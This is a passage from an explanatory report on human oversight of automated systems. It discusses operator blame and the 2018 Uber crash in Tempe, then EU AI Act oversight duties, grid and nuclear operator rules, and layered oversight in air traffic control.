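| Act | 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4 | Almost 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6 | 1 |

The operator does nothing, and the danger turns out to be real. By the first measure, the operator's causal share is high, because the operator supplied 79 per cent of the information. But the choice to do nothing was entirely reasonable, and on these figures such choices will go wrong 8 per cent of the time.

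This is a good, though incomplete, answer to the objection because it separates what a person contributed from whether the person chose badly. But the measure depends on how the points are scaled. Dividing them all by ten raises the reasonableness of acting from almost 0 to about 0.2, even though the decision is unchanged. The measure also takes the person's knowledge as given, so someone who knew little because they were not looking could score well. An investigator would also have to judge the decision to look away.

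### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

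Surveys partly support the idea that operators are blamed even when they had little control. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people blame these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* considered the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Holding the first supervisor more responsible may be fair if supervision gives that person real control, but not if they only appear to be in charge.

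Participants in the three studies in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in similar roles. The public therefore does not put all the blame on the human. But blaming a machine has no consequences until someone holds its maker to account.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found failures by the driver, the software and the company.

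| | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The driver | She repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip, and looked up only about a second before the impact |
| The software | It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path |
| The company | It had cut the crew from two people to one, rarely checked how its drivers behaved, and had no adequate measures against complacency |

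Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected an emergency, but the engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in automated mode. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

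The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

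The outcome fits Elish's idea, since only the driver faced criminal charges although the company had made several of the decisions that led to the crash. Uber did, however, reach a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. As in the dispute over the 2025 blackout, a finding that several parties contributed did not settle who was legally liable.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She had a working brake and steering wheel, so she could control the car as long as she watched the road, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse. Her neglect and Uber's poor design can both deserve blame.

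The crash also shows that a low share, as Douer and Meyer define it, can count against an operator. While Vasquez looked at her phone, the software determined what the car did, so her share was close to zero. An attentive driver would have had a large share, because a person could recognise a pedestrian whom the software could not classify. Vasquez's low share is therefore evidence that she failed to do her job, but a low share at the dairy is evidence in the operator's favour, because even an ideal operator there would have had a share of zero.

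### What would make human control meaningful?

One proposal for preventing such cases is to require "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing.

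The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that they are morally answerable for its effects. Both conditions build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for actions that arise from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

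Neither condition requires the operator to be able to step in at every moment. A nuclear plant's automatic protection could meet both if it reliably does what its designers have good reason to want and those designers accept responsibility for it. Douer and Meyer assume that control is meaningful only if the human helps cause the outcome. By their standard, the plant's operators would have no meaningful control over the protection. Both views can be right, since the first is about control by people in general and the second is about control by the person on duty.

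Uber's test car failed the tracking condition because its software could not respond to a good reason to brake, the presence of a pedestrian anywhere on the road. The tracing condition is harder to judge because it requires the same person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Vasquez had the duty to watch the road, but the engineers knew how the software treated pedestrians.

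Critics object that the concept of meaningful human control is too vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no generally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use in legislation, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons should count when designers, operators and the public have different ones. Nor does the tracing condition specify how much a person has to understand.

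Douer and Meyer warn against meeting such demands just by adding a person. Their example is a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on, with no other information. A company could train the operator in how the weapon works, have them sign a form accepting responsibility, and claim to have met the tracing condition. The operator would still be unable to tell a right target from a wrong one, and so would still be a moral crumple zone.

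## What do laws and operating rules require of the human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a grid company that uses the system, must choose suitable people to oversee it. Neither of the two main articles on oversight places a duty on the operator personally.

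### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. The second column applies them to software that manages the overloaded line.

| What overseers must be able to do | On the overloaded line |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Know that the software has no record of repair crews |
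| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept its proposals without enough checking |
| Interpret its output correctly | See that "switch the breakers" rests on a wind forecast and a comparison of costs |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the switching and call the power stations |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | Stop the software without leaving a switching sequence half finished |

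The first duty depends on providers knowing the limits of their own product. For example, a provider would have to disclose that a flight-planning program treats the weather forecast as certain, but could overlook that assumption as easily as Layton and colleagues did in one of their cases.

The second duty requires only awareness of automation bias, which does not make a person immune to it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier discuss how difficult this duty is to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it cannot control how many alarms the operator handles at once or whether managers reward quick approval.

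The article's requirement on interpretation takes into account the tools and methods available, so it may be less strict for a system whose output nobody has found a good way to explain.

The fourth duty comes closest to giving the operator the final decision, since it covers "any particular situation", but it sets no minimum time for using an override. A provider could offer a two-second veto and claim to have complied. An authority could answer that the Act requires effective oversight, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, and that nobody can oversee anything effectively in two seconds. All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which probably allows automatic protection that must act faster than a person can.

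The duty to provide a stop function suits a factory robot better than a power grid. Stopping the software leaves the grid running, and the operator has to take over the grid in whatever state the software left it. If software rearranges the grid as freely as the agents in Marot and colleagues' competition did, the grid would be in a "safe state" only if the operator could also understand it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

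Deployers largely decide how to organise their staff. Article 26 does not specify the number of people per shift, the length of their training or how often they should practise without the system. Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company that cut a crew from two to one, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe, would not automatically break either article. An authority would have to show that the remaining person lacked the necessary support.

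### Which control-room tools does the Act cover?

The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, an AI tool for infrastructure has to meet three conditions:

- Its provider intends it as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or damage.
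- It helps to run road traffic, an electricity, gas, heating or water supply, or critical digital infrastructure such as cloud computing centres.
- The company using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The second condition does not include railways or air traffic. AI in trains or aircraft can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to each sector's own safety rules.

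The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from electricity grids.

| AI tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage, so that the operator can switch loads | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No |
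| Forecasts energy demand, while other systems handle safety | No |

The first two tools are hard to tell apart. The Commission excludes the second because it only enriches the operator's decision, but the first also supports operators' decisions. The exclusion is also odd if, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the same draft guidelines. In that case, it should not matter that an operator checks the anomalies.

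The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning does not cause an outage, but does not address what happens when the tool fails to give a warning. Operators who rely on such a tool may take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. The Commission's better argument is that the tool is only one of several precautions, which holds as long as operators keep using the others.

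By these examples, GridOptions would probably not be high-risk, because it proposes plans and leaves the existing protection in place. Swissgrid's Optimizer, which activates energy without approval, is used in Switzerland, outside the EU. A similar tool in a member state would be harder to classify, because the Commission's example covers only the forecast. The Act may therefore leave out many tools that shape how operators interpret a situation.

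None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private grid company could install a tool in November 2027 and use it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

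The technical standards are late as well. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. That standard covers providers' quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, and not human oversight.

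DIN, the German standards body, published a draft standard on human oversight for comment in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how long a veto in a grid control room should last. The Commission's guidelines were also still a draft in September 2026, although the consultation had closed in June.

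### Certified grid operators and licensed reactor operators

North American rules for the power grid and nuclear plants specify who may operate the controls and what that person or company must do, whatever software the control room uses.

The mandatory standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability body, require grid companies and reliability coordinators to fill real-time posts that affect reliability only with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through further training. Companies that control the most critical parts of the grid must also use simulators or similar technology to train operators for emergencies. FirstEnergy's operators lacked such training in 2003.

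An early NERC standard expressly required grid companies to give their operators the responsibility and authority to act in real time. The later version puts the duty on the company, which must act itself or issue operating instructions to keep its area reliable. Power stations and local distribution companies must obey these instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An operator therefore has the authority to order a power station to reduce its output, subject to these exceptions.

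Operators must also have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring equipment, so that IT staff cannot take it out of service without asking. Since 2018, companies have also needed a monitor that tells operators when the alarm software itself has failed. Such a monitor would have addressed the problem in Ohio more directly than any general duty to stay alert. An auditor can easily check this requirement by stopping the alarm software in a test system and seeing whether a message appears.

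American nuclear rules require each operator to hold an individual licence. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, and the licence lasts six years. To keep it active, operators normally must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may move the controls that directly change the reactor's power. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

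In an emergency, plant staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. Few rules give a person on shift so much authority, and the operator who holds it has years of training and a licence that can be revoked.

The shift requirement keeps operators familiar with the control room, but it does not guarantee the practice that Bainbridge had in mind, because an operator can spend seven shifts only watching an automated plant. Simulator training and regular retesting have to supply the rest of that practice.

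Newer reactors may need much less from their operators. In October 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors. The proposal distinguishes plants that need operators to help limit the consequences of an accident from plants that can limit them without human action. Operators at the second kind of plant could work under a general licence, so they would not each have to apply to the NRC for one. The company would train and test them under an NRC-approved programme. Somebody would still have to monitor the reactor at all times and be able to shut it down.

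Lighter licensing follows the rule that responsibility should match ability and control, since it asks less of operators when less depends on them. But an operator whose help is unnecessary can still do harm. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system was working until the operators reduced its flow. The case for lighter licensing is therefore strongest if the designer has also shown that the plant can withstand wrong actions by its operators.

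Guidance on AI in control rooms is newer and has no legal force. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, check whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They say people should remain responsible for safety, and warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The advice is consistent with much of the research on automation, but companies have to work out what it means for a given post.

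### Four conditions for one post

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and her colleagues proposed conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. As Faas and colleagues summarise them, the overseer needs all four of the following: the means to intervene (causal power); enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks (epistemic access); control over their own actions, which they might lack if exhausted or drunk (self-control); and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

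Suppose a night-shift operator supervises the software for the overloaded line. The software will switch the breakers at minute 5 unless the operator objects, and an order to the power stations has to go out by minute 8.

| Condition | What the operator needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A veto that works, and the authority to give orders to the power stations | The veto deadline moves to minute 15, when the power stations can no longer help in time |
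| Epistemic access | The forecast, the planned switching and the news about the repair crew | A colleague took the telephone call and did not pass it on |
| Self-control | Enough rest and attention to use the five minutes | It is the tenth hour of the shift and forty alarms have just arrived |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent harm, even at some cost | The manager demands an explanation for every veto but never for staying silent |

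Because all four conditions are needed together, small weaknesses in each add up. If each held on 90 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, all four would hold on only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). In practice the conditions are linked. For example, a tired operator also notices less, so tiredness can make two conditions fail at once.

Articles 14 and 26 mainly address the first two conditions, through powers to override and stop the system and duties on understanding, interpretation and training. They offer little for the other two beyond "necessary support". American nuclear rules are more specific about self-control, requiring drug and alcohol testing and normally limiting operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days.

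Rules cannot make an overseer motivated, but a company can avoid punishing people for doing the job well. At the Israeli dairy that Douer and colleagues studied, some staff held an operator responsible for the cost of checking a suspicious alert. An operator who expects to be blamed in this way has a reason to stay silent.

The four conditions are a useful checklist for finding where oversight is weak. The operator whose veto comes too late and the one who never heard about the crew need different fixes, since more training would not help the first and a better veto would not help the second. But the conditions do not include thresholds. "Enough knowledge to recognise the risk" nearly restates the goal, and only a test with real operators can show how much knowledge is enough.

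### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for example to support decisions about individuals. In his view, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He argued that the promise of oversight then makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, since it can point to the person who checks it. That person is also a convenient target for blame when something goes wrong.

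Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. For a grid tool, the first step would mean giving operators a mix of good and bad plans and publishing how many of the bad ones they rejected. The published evaluation of GridOptions contained no such test.

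One reply is that the AI Act does not let human oversight replace other safeguards. Article 14 aims oversight especially at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. If authorities apply the draft guidelines as Mondaq describes them, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a person to approve the output. These rules answer part of the second step. But a system can meet every technical requirement and still make errors that its overseer cannot see, and regulators may tolerate more of those errors if they believe someone is watching.

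The legal scholar Johann Laux accepted in 2024 that overseers are unreliable, and proposed building distrust of them into institutions, much as democracies do with officials. Overseers would, for instance, have to justify their decisions and answer to others for them. This is more practical for decisions that can wait than for those made in a control room, where getting a second opinion may take longer than the time available.

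Control rooms also differ from the offices Green had in mind. Their operators train for years, can rehearse failures in a simulator and often see the effects of an action within minutes. These differences make the first step of his argument less certain for control rooms but don't refute it, since even professional pilots approved conflicting clearances in Olson and Sarter's experiment. Either way, Green seems right to demand evidence before adoption. That evidence is easier to gather for a control room than for a welfare office, because a company can simulate a power grid more realistically than a family's circumstances.

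### Oversight in several layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into at least three layers instead of expecting one person at a screen to provide all of it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The group came out of a 2025 seminar with researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They apply the layers to air traffic control, where AI can predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast collisions and recommend new flight paths.

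| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Collision alerts, predicted paths, workload in each sector | Accept, change or override a recommendation; switch off a function; merge or split sectors |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers | Error patterns, incidents, rejected recommendations | Change or retrain the software; switch to a backup |
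| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audits and incident reports | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend the system |

In each layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer. To monitor well, they must have relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible in the time and circumstances.

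The systemic layer can catch faults that no single controller would recognise. Suppose a wrong wind estimate spoils one prediction in 500, and each controller sees 100 predictions in a shift. A single controller sees the error about once in five shifts and may dismiss it as bad luck. Fifty controllers together see it about ten times per shift, so an engineer who reads all their reports has a good chance of spotting the pattern. The software also has to record the wind estimates it used, or the engineer will see that the predictions are wrong but be unable to find out why.

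More layers of oversight also create more points where responsibility can become unclear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the air-traffic case, they identified unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk, along with the controllers' workload. The researchers used the template to identify these weaknesses on paper in four fields, but they have not yet measured whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

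Later layers also cannot make up for an option missing from the first. Aircraft in flight cannot stop while somebody investigates, so a controller who switches off a faulty function has to handle the same traffic without it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that controllers' ability to monitor aircraft is the main limit on how many an airspace can take. If AI raises that limit from, say, 15 aircraft in a sector to 20, switching it off leaves the controller with five too many. Controllers can then use their authority to stop the system only if the air traffic service keeps traffic at a level they can manage by hand, or can reduce it before they lose track of the aircraft.
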